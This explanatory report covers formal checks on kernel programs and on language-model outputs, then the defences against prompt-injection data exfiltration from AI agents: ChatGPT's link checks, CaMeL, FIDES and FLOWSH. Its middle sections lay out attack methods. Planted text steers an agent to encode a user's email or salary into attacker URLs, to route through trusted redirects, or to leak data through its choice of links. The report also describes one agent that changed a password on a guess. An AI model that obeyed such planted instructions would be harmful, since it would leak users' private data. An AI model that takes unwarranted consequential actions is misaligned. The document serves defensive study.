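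The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page describes how the verifier simulates a program along its possible paths, tracking the range each value could fall in rather than the actual value. A byte read from a packet lies between 0 and 255. After the program multiplies it by 14, the result is at most 3,570. If the program tests whether a value is greater than 8, the value's minimum is 9 on the branch where the test passes and its maximum is 8 on the other. The verifier accepts a memory access only if every value in the tracked range is safe. To read bytes 12 and 13 of a packet, a program must first test that the packet has at least 14 bytes. Without that test, the verifier rejects the program, even if every packet it would receive is long enough.

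#### Safe programs that it rejects

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, searched the histories of three popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes that programmers had made to get past the verifier, all to programs that were already safe. They searched for problems with the verifier, so the count doesn't show how often it rejects safe programs. The most common remedy, in 27 cases, was to break up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limit on analysis. Developers of one caching system had to write seven programs where two would otherwise have been enough.

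Many other rejections depend on details the programmer never sees. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds one to a field of its input and returns the last bit of the result. The source code is correct, but the verifier rejects the program when it is compiled without optimization, because the verifier classifies a value as an ordinary number when the program uses it as an address.

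A verifier's false alarms can do serious harm. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes an outage in which a machine restarted, the verifier rejected valid programs from Cilium, a widely used networking system, and an entire cluster of machines lost its connections. The paper traces a family of such failures to code that can never run. The verifier keeps several descriptions of each value, including its range and its known bits. Suppose the range is 0 to 15 but the bits show that the value is exactly 15. A branch for "10 or less" is then impossible. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it followed the branch and narrowed the range to 0 to 10. It then combined this range with the bits and got a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10. This contradiction showed that the branch was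 dead, but the verifier reset the range to "anything" and carried on. It could then reject the program for something that would never happen.

Linux developers had spent more than three years patching individual contradictions between the descriptions of a value. Vishwanathan and colleagues add a test that detects every such contradiction, with an average overhead of 1.48% in their benchmarks. The kernel has adopted the test's central operation.

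#### Unsafe programs that it accepted

The verifier has also accepted unsafe programs. To save time, it skips a path if it has already accepted a more general case at the same point in the program. In 2023 an error in this shortcut allowed programs to read and write arbitrary kernel memory, which the verifier is meant to prevent. Google (2023) found the error with a tool that generates about 35,000 programs a minute, runs those the verifier accepts and looks for misbehavior.

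According to Vishwanathan and colleagues, the Agni project has proved that the verifier handles arithmetic and conditional jumps soundly, up to a recent kernel version. Those proofs cover how the verifier updates its ranges at each instruction, but the 2023 error was in its decision to skip a path. The proofs also assume that at least one real value fits the verifier's description. No value does on a dead branch, so they didn't reveal the contradictions behind the rejected programs. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) adds that the verifier's code is large and changes with every kernel release, so keeping it correct gets steadily harder.

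A property can therefore be checkable even when the program that checks it is too complicated to trust. Jia and colleagues report that the eBPF project no longer tries to support users without administrator rights, and they describe the verifier's checks as a way to catch honest programming errors rather than stop attackers. However, *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) still calls the verifier a security boundary that must handle untrusted programs. If Jia and colleagues are right, the verifier is much like the classifier in auto mode, useful against accidents but doubtful against a determined attacker.

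#### Bringing the proofs back

Several groups now want to return to Necula's division of labor. In *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, Sun (2025) proposed a change to Linux for programs the verifier would otherwise reject. The kernel sends the fact it needs in order to continue to an ordinary program outside the kernel, where a general-purpose solver with more than 500,000 lines of code looks for a proof. The kernel trusts only its own proof checker, which has about 5,000 lines.

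In Sun's example, a calculation can produce only 0 or −134, and the program then tests whether the result is −136. The verifier tracks each bit separately and does not record that the bits change together, so it treats −136 as possible. It follows the impossible branch and finds an error there. The solver proves in 715 steps that the branch can never run, the kernel checks the steps, and the program passes. With this addition, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The checker took about three seconds on the largest proofs, which were around 8 megabytes.

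Fink and colleagues would go further and have the kernel check a complete certificate for each program, including the loop invariants. Their prototype covers only part of eBPF. Rex, a system by Jia and colleagues, instead drops the verifier, requires programs to be written in a safe subset of Rust and uses timers to stop any that run too long. Programmers no longer have to satisfy two checkers, but the kernel's safety then depends on the whole Rust compiler.

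### Bounding what a language model will write

Program verification works on code that people can read step by step, whereas a language model's behavior depends on billions of learned numbers and its output is partly random. Even so, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed limits on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt has a given property.

The property can be anything that a fixed procedure can decide from the finished response, such as "contains none of these 3,294 email addresses". A model writes a response one token (a short fragment of text) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. Let q be the total probability of all responses that have the property. Computing q exactly would mean examining every possible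 response, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length.

BEAVER builds a tree of partial responses. At each step it takes the most probable unresolved branch. If the response is unfinished, it runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If the response is complete, it checks the property. At any moment,

(probability of responses found to comply) ≤ q ≤ 1 − (probability of responses found to violate).

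Suppose the compliant responses found so far have a total probability of 0.55 and the violating ones 0.15. Then q lies between 0.55 and 0.85, whatever the unexplored 0.30 contains. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if q is at least 0.9 and risky if it is lower, so this prompt is certainly risky. If the bounds were on either side of 0.9, the prompt would be undecided. The method is conservative in the same way as the eBPF verifier, except that it reports uncertain cases as undecided instead of rejecting them.

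The researchers tested five models with public weights on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Most prompts included instructions meant to provoke bad behavior. For toxic text, they certified 279 prompts as risky for Llama-3.3-70B and one as safe, and left 20 undecided. When they drew responses at random and applied the same logic, they certified only 34 as risky, even with more than four times as many runs of the model. Insecure code was harder, and they left between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model. Each prompt took about two minutes.

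These limits are sound, but they guarantee less than the word "safe" suggests. A prompt with q = 0.9 counts as safe, yet ten independent responses to it would include at least one violation about 65% of the time. Each result holds only for one exact prompt, one way of sampling from the model, and responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens, far fewer than an agent usually produces. Extending the results to a population of prompts requires sampling from it, which again gives a statistical estimate.

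The property may also be a poor stand-in for the harm. For code, the property was a set of pattern rules, so a completion with a flaw that no rule describes counts as secure. For toxicity, it was the score from Detoxify, a trained classifier. BEAVER gives exact limits on how often a model's text will pass Detoxify, but it doesn't test whether Detoxify's scores are correct.

A developer who controls the system could use a gate to check each response against the same property and block every violation, without knowing q. Wadhwa and colleagues consider the case where a company has published a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model without the gate, so only the probabilities in the model itself are left to measure.

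## Checking whether a web address was already public

A program can't reliably tell whether a web address contains a user's private data, because an agent can encode the data in countless ways. Like the eBPF verifier, the link check that OpenAI announced for ChatGPT in January 2026 accepts only a smaller set of cases that a program can recognize. It accepts addresses already recorded by a crawler, a program that explores the web. OpenAI adopted this rule after about two years in which researchers kept finding ways around its looser ones.

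### How an address carries data

To open a page, a browser sends the page's address to the website, and websites commonly log the addresses they receive. The first part of a web address names the site, but the site's owner decides what the rest means. An attacker can therefore plant text that tells an agent to add the user's email address to the end of a web address on the attacker's site and open the result. The attacker can then read the email address in the site's log, even if the page doesn't exist.

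Data can leak this way without the user clicking a link. An app that displays an answer containing an image requests the image immediately, and an agent may load a page in the background to preview a link. OpenAI points out that this can happen even if the model writes nothing sensitive in the chat. The attacker can put text where the agent will read it and can see the requests that reach at least one website, but cannot otherwise see the conversation.

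### Why trusted-site lists failed

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported the leak to OpenAI in April 2023. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft fixed it the following month by generally preventing images from loading. OpenAI's first fix came in December 2023. Before displaying an image, the ChatGPT website sent the image's address to an OpenAI service called url_safe, which classified the address as safe or unsafe.

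OpenAI did not publish the criteria. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes early tests in which Rehberger tried 36 similar addresses on one site and the service passed nine for no apparent reason. Other researchers later inferred some of the rules. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) lists trust in the site's name among the factors. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* found that the service accepted any page on OpenAI's own site, and warned that a single redirect there could be enough to defeat the check.

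A redirect forwards a website's visitor to another address. Many respectable sites use redirects, so a link can begin on a trusted site and end on an attacker's. Tenable found that the service always accepted addresses on one large search engine, whose result links forward visitors to the sites it lists. Every site in its results therefore had a trusted address that led to it.

Trusted sites can also leak data through their request logs. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* identifies two sites that url_safe treated as safe even though an outsider could read those logs. A site's reputation is evidence about its owner's honesty, but it is little evidence about who else can see the requests.

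OpenAI could have followed each redirect to its destination and removed the leaky sites from the list, but the list would still have been too short because people visit far more sites than anyone can vet. OpenAI expected a strict list to produce so many needless warnings that users would learn to click through them without thinking.

### Addresses the agent may not alter

Another of OpenAI's rules let ChatGPT open an address that it found in an email or on a page but not change it, so ChatGPT could not add private data to the end. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* reports that the security firm Radware found a way to leak data without altering any address. Radware told OpenAI in September 2025 and went public in January 2026, after a fix on December 16. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026), OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from opening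 any link in an email unless the address appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it in the chat.

Anthropic built a similar rule into the tool that its Claude models use to fetch web pages. The rule lets Claude open only the exact addresses that the user entered or that Claude's search tool returned. When the tool came out in September 2025, Anthropic still advised developers not to use it where Claude handles sensitive data alongside untrusted text (Willison, 2025). Ayush Paul found that the tool also followed links on pages it had already fetched, and used this gap to extract a user's name, home city and employer (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, and has since stopped the tool from following those links.

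Both gaps exist because an attacker can supply addresses. An unaltered address contains nothing the agent added, but someone who writes all the links on a page can still learn something from which ones the agent opens.

### Two requests through the current check

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to compare two pension plans and mentions their salary. ChatGPT finds a newspaper article on the subject and proposes to open it. The check looks up the article's exact address in an index built by OpenAI's crawler. The crawler scans public pages as a search engine does and has no access to conversations, accounts or other personal data. The address is in the index, so ChatGPT loads the article without interrupting the user.

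Now suppose a comment under the article contains planted text that persuades the agent to load an image from an address ending in the user's salary. The check looks up this address too, but the crawler has never encountered it because the agent has just made it up, so the request goes to the fallback. ChatGPT may tell the agent to try a different website. Otherwise it shows the user a warning, headed "Check this link is safe", that the link is not verified and may share data from the conversation with a third party. The warning displays the address and has buttons to copy or open the link.

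A user who reads the address carefully may notice the salary. If the agent has encoded the salary, the user will see only a string of meaningless characters and will have to decide whether to trust the site, which is the judgment the check was meant to avoid.

Addresses that the user types are an exception. Embrace The Red understands the rule to mean that ChatGPT treats such an address as safe for the rest of the chat. This fits the reasoning behind the check, since the user chose the address before the agent could add anything to it. OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url and also applies it to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, a feature that compiles reports from many sources.

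Many harmless addresses will fail the check. The crawler can't have recorded a page published a minute ago, a private link to a shared document, or the results page for a search nobody has made before. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how much legitimate browsing the check interrupts.

### What a match establishes

OpenAI claims only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain the user's private data. Some public addresses contain secrets. *The Silent Spill* (Ramadan, Abdou and colleagues, 2026) examined about six million addresses from public collections and identified 12,331 potential exposures, or roughly 0.2%, including working password-reset links and keys to online services.

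These findings weaken the guarantee less than they might seem to. An indexed address may contain a secret, such as somebody's password, but that secret was already public. Because the address existed independently of the conversation, an agent that opens it does not give the website a secret from the conversation.

Requiring an exact match also largely prevents leaks through redirects, for the same reason. The agent can't write anything into the address, so a redirect has no added data to forward. Under the trusted-site rule, the agent could write private data into an address on a trusted site, and the site would pass it on.

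However, the index is independent of the user but not of attackers, who can publish pages, wait for the crawler to record them and later see which ones an agent opens. OpenAI's technical paper on the check, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges this remaining leak, according to Embrace The Red.

### How much a choice can reveal

Security researchers call an unintended route for information a covert channel. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) takes from earlier work on the subject the principle that "a covert-channel claim is a capacity claim and must be quantified." For the link check, the calculation is short. If an attacker can observe requests to N indexed addresses, each request picks out one of the N and so conveys at most

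log₂ N bits,

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 16 addresses, the limit is log₂ 16 = 4 bits per request.

Without the check, an agent could write 1,000 characters of its own into an address. If each character is one of 64 letters, digits and symbols, it carries 6 bits, and the whole address carries 6,000 bits. An attacker limited to 16 fixed addresses gets 4 bits per request, so would need 1,500 requests to get the same amount of data. Publishing more pages helps the attacker only slowly, because doubling the number of addresses adds one bit per request. A million indexed addresses would give about 20 bits per request.

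The check is therefore much better at protecting long documents than short facts. A ten-digit phone number has 10 billion possible values, or about 33.2 bits, so nine requests at 4 bits each would be enough to leak it. Whether the user has a particular illness is a single bit, which one request could leak.

The formula counts only which address the agent opens. The timing and number of requests can also carry information, though less reliably. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared these signals in a test with four options. An observer who saw which link the agent opened identified the right option 93.8% of the time, against 58.6% for an observer who relied on timing.

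Agents may also fall well short of the limit. When Liang and colleagues offered up to 16 links instead of four, accuracy fell to 50%. If the errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, each request conveyed less information with 16 links (about 1.0 bits) than with four (about 1.6 bits). These agents chose whichever link seemed most relevant to the task. An agent following planted instructions about which link to open might come closer to the limit.

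But small amounts of information add up. Liang and colleagues tested four agents, each with three different models, on 500 questions from the StackExchange websites. From an average of 6.5 choices per question, they reconstructed the question's main concepts with an F1 score of 0.89. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true concepts recovered with the share of guesses that are correct. If every choice had four options, 6.5 choices would convey at most 13 bits, enough to single out one topic from about 8,000.

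Four existing defenses, including one that labels data and tracks where it goes, lowered the scores by no more than 0.03. None of them checked whether the exact address was already public. Such a check might make the attack harder, because it would at least stop an agent from automatically opening links that the attacker created during the conversation.

### Caching and limits on repeat visits

Embrace The Red suggests two additions to OpenAI's check. ChatGPT could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and reuse it if the agent requests the page again, or it could refuse to visit the same address twice in one session. The website would then receive at most one request for each address while the copy lasts or, with the second addition, during the session.

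The effect depends on whether the attacker can tell the order in which the requests were made. Rehberger notes that requests may arrive out of order. The table shows the limits for 16 addresses over a whole session, again ignoring timing.

| What the attacker can observe | Most that can leak | Requests needed for a ten-digit phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat visits, in order | 4 bits per request, with no overall limit | 9 |
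| One visit per address, in order | About 46 bits in total | 10 |
| One visit per address, order unknown | 16 bits in total | Not possible |

If an attacker can see the order of the visits, a ban on repeats hardly slows the leak of a phone number. The agent has 16 options for its first visit, 15 for its second and so on, so ten visits allow about 29 billion sequences, more than enough to cover all 10 billion phone numbers. If the attacker can't see the order, they learn only which of the 16 addresses the agent visited. That allows 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns, far too few to identify a phone number.

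An attacker can get around even the stricter limit by publishing more pages. With 1,024 addresses, the choice of which ones to visit can convey up to 1,024 bits, or about 128 characters of ordinary text, even without any information about order. Limits on repeats therefore work best when combined with a limit on the number of requests. Rehberger proposed a similar limit in 2023, when he advised OpenAI to display at most a handful of images in each answer.

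Tenable observed in 2025 that ChatGPT kept copies of some pages, since it answered a second question about the same address without opening the page again. A copy made during the first visit doesn't hide that visit, so to hide which page the agent chooses, the system has to fetch the pages before the agent makes its choice.

Liang and colleagues tested a defense that downloads everything a page links to, whatever the user asked about. The agent then reads the local copies. If it needs something else, the system fetches that page together with others picked independently of the task. The attacker's F1 score on the StackExchange questions fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The attacker still recovered 91% of the true concepts, but they were mixed with so many wrong ones that only 29% of the guesses were correct. The system fetched 4.3 times as many pages and spent about 1.3 times as long running the model.

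OpenAI announced a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, in February 2026 and began rolling it out to personal accounts in June (Willison, 2026). In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of pages. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says that no live requests leave the company's controlled network. If that holds, an attacker's website receives no information from the agent's browsing, however many indexed pages the attacker owns. This property is also simpler than matching addresses against an index, because the system no longer has to decide which live requests to allow.

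This protection makes ChatGPT considerably less useful. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be out of date or missing. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, may not show images from the web, and can't use Deep Research or agent mode, in which it carries out tasks on websites. OpenAI recommends the setting for people and organizations that handle sensitive data, but doesn't guarantee that it will prevent every leak, partly because data can also leak through connected apps.

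### A test of the whole product

*The Framing Gap* (2026) reports a test of injection attacks that tried to make OpenAI's models reveal a confidential value. Some versions of the attack worked every time against a model reached through the developer interface, but none of the 48 valid trials against ChatGPT succeeded.

Zero successes in 48 independent trials would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 6%, by the rule of thumb used for auto mode. The result also doesn't show that the link check was responsible. The researchers couldn't see inside the product and did not attribute the difference to any one safeguard. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model's safety training leads it to refuse. To measure the check alone, a tester would need a model that complies with the attack and a way to turn the check off.

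### Requests that never reach the check

Data could also leave ChatGPT without passing through the link check. ChatGPT analyzes data by running code in a separate environment that was supposed to have no direct outside connection. The security company Check Point found that code there could still send lookups to the domain name system (DNS), the directory computers use to find a website from its name. These lookups could carry data to an attacker before anyone requested a page. Users saw no warning because ChatGPT did not treat a lookup as a transfer of data. The Hacker News reported that OpenAI fixed the flaw on February 20, 2026, about three weeks after announcing the link check, and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited the flaw.

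OpenAI has also had to add the protection to each product separately. The 2023 version ran in the ChatGPT website, so the iPhone app remained exposed until OpenAI updated it. Rehberger warns that developers who don't know about the new check may build features without it. PromptArmor, a security company, describes such a case in a tool that OpenAI provides for developers to review logs. In its example, an app that helps banks verify their customers' identities blocks a poisoned answer instead of displaying it. When a developer later opens the log, the viewer leaks the data by loading an image from an address that the model wrote.

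Sometimes another company's software makes the web request. People increasingly talk to agents through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram, which can fetch a preview of any link in a message. PromptArmor found that an agent can leak data just by writing a link, because the app requests the page without waiting for anyone to click. A check on the agent's own web requests won't catch this, so the developer would also have to turn off previews or check addresses in the agent's messages.

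A page whose address matches can also be false or contain planted instructions. Tenable got its own test sites into ChatGPT's search results, then served planted instructions only when ChatGPT's browser visited. A page's owner can change its content without changing its address, so the agent may read something different from what the crawler saw. Planted instructions on an indexed page can still distort ChatGPT's answer or lead it to misuse another tool.

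## Tracking where data came from before an agent acts

OpenAI's link check works because there is an independent record of which addresses are public. Most tool calls have no such record. Whether an agent should send an email or pay a bill depends on whose words led it to act and on who may see the data involved. Information-flow control labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, so ordinary code can check both. Dorothy Denning published the underlying model in 1976, and researchers at Google DeepMind and Microsoft have recently adapted it to AI agents.

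### Labels and the join rule

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, start from the simplest set of labels. One label records whether data is trusted or untrusted, and another records whether it is public or secret. Each pair of levels has an order, written ⊑, which gives the direction in which data may move freely:

trusted ⊑ untrusted and public ⊑ secret.

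Data may move from a public place to a secret one, but not the other way. Likewise, trusted data may go into an untrusted document, but untrusted data may not drive an action that requires trust. The secrecy levels and the trust levels each form an ordered set that mathematicians call a lattice.

When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive of their levels. This operation is the join, written ⊔:

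trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted and public ⊔ secret = secret.

Two levels of secrecy are often too coarse, because people share a document with some colleagues and not others. Costa and colleagues therefore also use labels that list the permitted readers. The join of two labels keeps only the readers on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both.

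The join rule becomes overly restrictive when applied to a language model. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so the system gives each output the join of the labels of everything in the model's context, meaning all the text the model has received so far. This includes the label of an email even if the email had no effect on the output.

### Two policies

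Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two policies that they consider sufficient for most practical cases:

- **Trusted action.** The agent may make a call only if it decided on the call in a trusted context. Any detail that has to be reliable, such as the recipient of a payment, must also be trusted.
- **Permitted flow.** The agent may send data only if every recipient is one of the data's permitted readers.

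Actions with consequences, such as a payment, must satisfy the trusted-action policy. A call that sends data out passes if it satisfies that policy, meaning that no untrusted text influenced the decision to send, or if the recipients are allowed to see the data. In the first case, the system assumes that the user meant to share the data. Calls without consequences always pass.

### The labels for one short task

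In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager. One email contains a planted instruction to send the top email in the mailbox to an attacker. Suppose the company labels internal email as trusted and outside email as untrusted, and counts an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. The label on the agent's context then changes as the agent reads the emails.

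| What the agent reads | Label of the new text | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
| An update from Priya to the user and the manager | Trusted; Priya, user, manager | Trusted; Priya, user, manager |
| A supplier's email to the user, with the planted text | Untrusted; supplier, user | Untrusted; user only |

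If the agent follows the planted text, it proposes an email to the attacker. The context is untrusted and the attacker isn't a permitted reader, so the call fails both policies and the gate blocks it. The gate never interprets the supplier's email, so the attacker can't get past the gate with better wording.

Now suppose the agent ignores the planted text and tries to send the summary to the manager. The context is still untrusted, and the manager wasn't a recipient of the supplier's email, so this call violates both policies too. The user gets a false alarm about an action they requested. If the agent had read only Priya's update, the call would have satisfied both policies.

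Combining labels can only make them more restrictive, so data in a long session tends to end up labelled "untrusted and secret", a problem called label creep. CaMeL and FIDES, the two best-known designs for agents, both try to avoid it by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

### CaMeL

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) recalls his 2023 proposal for a system with two language models. A planning model takes the user's request and can call tools. A reading model handles untrusted text but has no tools. The reading model's answers go into named variables, which the planning model can use without seeing their contents. For example, it can give the command "display summary 1" without reading the summary. Instructions planted in the untrusted text therefore can't make the planning model call another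 tool.

The design did not stop an attacker from changing the data used in a plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The reading model has to find the address, and if an attacker has planted text in the notes, it may return the attacker's address instead. The agent then sends the document to the attacker, even though it followed the correct plan.

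CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) closes this gap by tagging every value with its sources and permitted readers. The planning model receives the user's request but none of the data, and writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program and applies the tags. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), each policy is a small Python function that receives the proposed call and the tags on its arguments, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

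#### An injected recipient

In Willison's example, a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. An attacker could have written that email and given their own address as Bob's.

1. The planning model writes a program with three steps: fetch the last email, have the reading model extract Bob's address, and send the reminder to that address. It hasn't seen the email.
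2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The reading model returns the attacker's address. The program accepts only something in the form of an email address, so the reading model can't return a paragraph of instructions. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. The program calls the email tool, whose policy requires a trusted recipient. The address isn't one the user has approved, so the interpreter holds the message and asks the user.

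The interpreter would display the same question if the address really were Bob's new one, because it checks where the address came from, not whether it is correct. If the attacker had written "forward the whole mailbox to me", the instruction would have had no effect, because the program contains no step that forwards the mailbox.

The policies restrict where data goes and which actions it can cause, but they don't protect its accuracy. Planted text can still make a summary false. If the planning model wrote a program that branches depending on what an email says, planted text can also influence which branch runs, but it can't add a new one.

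Dividing the work this way also helps privacy. The company that runs the planning model never receives the user's emails. The reading model's task is easier, so it can be a smaller model that runs on the user's own device.

#### Results on AgentDojo

The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments, and 949 combinations of a task with a planted attack. CaMeL solved 67% of the tasks according to the abstract of its paper's first version. According to the revised version, it solved 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

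The result depends heavily on the model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) repeats CaMeL's published figures for GPT-4o, 53.6% of tasks solved and no successful attacks. In the paper's own run without a defense, GPT-4o solved 83.0% of tasks, and 57.7% of attacks succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task. A retest in *SecureClaw* (2026) also found no successful attacks, but CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 tasks.

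Some of the loss comes from planning without seeing the data. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before any output exists, so it needs an exact description of the format. It also can't plan a task such as "do whatever is on my to-do list", where the steps depend on the list's contents.

The absence of successful attacks is weak evidence by itself. Bhagwatkar and colleagues got the same result with a much simpler defense, a language model that removes suspicious text from each tool result. The agent still solved 74.1% of tasks. They conclude that the benchmarks need stronger attacks. Their filter relies on learned judgment, so its score holds only for the attacks they tried. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on test scores and holds even when an attacker completely controls the reading model, as long as the tags and policies are right.

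### FIDES

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each step as it goes. It maintains a label on the model's context and tries to keep that context trusted. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. Other data goes straight into the context.

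The planning model can then pass the variable to a tool, have an isolated reading model answer a question about it, or open it. Opening the variable adds its label to the context, which restricts what the agent can do afterwards.

This removes the false alarm in the project-summary task. The supplier's email stays in one variable, the reading model writes a summary into another, and the planning model sends the summary to the manager. The planning model chose the action and the recipient from the user's request, so the call satisfies the trusted-action policy. The planted text can no longer cause an email to be sent to the attacker, although it might still make the reading model produce an empty summary.

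#### Letting one bit through

Some tasks require the planning model to use information from untrusted data. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES can force the reading model to answer only "yes" or "no". By the formula used for the link check, this answer carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which is very unlikely to be enough for an instruction. A policy can therefore let the planning model read the answer and still act.

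FIDES supports such policies by adding the data's type to its label. A yes-or-no answer ranks lowest, a choice from a fixed list comes next, and free text ranks highest. An attacker who controls one of the emails can still change a "no" to a "yes" and put a false meeting in the calendar. Costa and colleagues left the type labels out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them.

#### What the labels guarantee

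Costa and colleagues prove that their labelled planning loop enforces explicit secrecy, which means that secret data can't move directly into a place that an outsider can read. The sequence of tool calls can still reveal something about that data, much as an agent's choice of links can.

Ruling that out as well would require comparing runs with different secrets, and Schneider's first condition excludes policies of that kind. Costa and colleagues considered enforcing a stricter rule instead, but it would in effect ban any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret. This rule stopped the "I'm running late" message in the earlier example.

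#### Results

This table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With policy checks on, AgentDojo counted three attacks against FIDES as successful, but Costa and colleagues examined them and found that none had really succeeded. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES and 152 against the ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted data prevented most attacks, but the planning model could still open a variable and follow instructions in it, so the guarantee comes from the policy checks.

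Better models avoid some of these failures. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls, and completion of the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68% with the reasoning model o1. Other failures will remain however good the model is. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to pay a bill. An injection works the same way, so a policy that blocks all action on untrusted text also blocks these tasks.

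An agent can still make a bad decision when its context contains only trusted data. In one task, the agent was supposed to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent guessed that a transaction was suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without opening the untrusted transaction descriptions. The policy allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

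The tests also had unusually good labels, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from, and the guarantee fails if it marks an attacker's text as trusted.

#### Fewer questions for the user

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing completion rates is unfair to systems like FIDES. Real agents without labels usually ask the user before any action with consequences, while an agent with labels has to ask only when a call fails the policy. They therefore counted how many approvals agents running on o3-mini needed for the AgentDojo tasks those agents completed.

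| Agent | Approvals needed on completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about every action with consequences | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Same agent, asks only when a policy check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |

Prudentia adds to FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and policies, so that the model can look for a plan that complies. Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks with no approvals.

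Prudentia can also let the user vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user answers one question instead of ten. But if the user overlooks a planted eleventh item, the agent can carry it out without further approval.

### Commands whose effects nobody can predict

FIDES and CaMeL check a tool call before it runs. This works when the call's effects are clear, as when an email tool sends a message to the address in the call. But coding agents do most of their work through a shell, or command line, where effects are harder to predict. One command may start other programs, open hundreds of files and contact several servers, and what it does can depend on a script it has just downloaded.

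*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find related work and compare it with a confidential project. One of the papers the agent downloads contains planted instructions to install a comparison tool. Installing the tool overwrites protected files with the attacker's code, and running it on the project's design document sends the document to the attacker. None of this is apparent from the wording of the commands. A strict sandbox, which limits the files and servers a command can reach, would block both the attack and the user's task.

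FLOWSH is a shell that monitors what a command does and applies the policies to its effects:

1. It runs each command in a sandbox whose only links to the outside are files and a network proxy, a program that relays all traffic.
2. An eBPF program in the kernel records which files the command opens, and the proxy records which servers it contacts.
3. FLOWSH joins the labels of all these sources with the label of the agent's context.
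4. Changes to files go into a separate layer, so the real files stay as they were. When the command ends, FLOWSH checks the changes against the policy and either applies them or asks the user.
5. The proxy holds each network request until FLOWSH has checked the destination against the command's label at that moment. A request that fails never leaves the machine.

The label of a command c is therefore

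label(c) = label(context) ⊔ labels of the files opened ⊔ labels of the servers contacted,

joined with the labels of any variables that the agent put into the command.

FLOWSH must treat file changes and requests differently because it can discard a file change later but can't take back a request that a server has received. Even a request to read a page counts as sending data, since the address it asks for can contain a secret.

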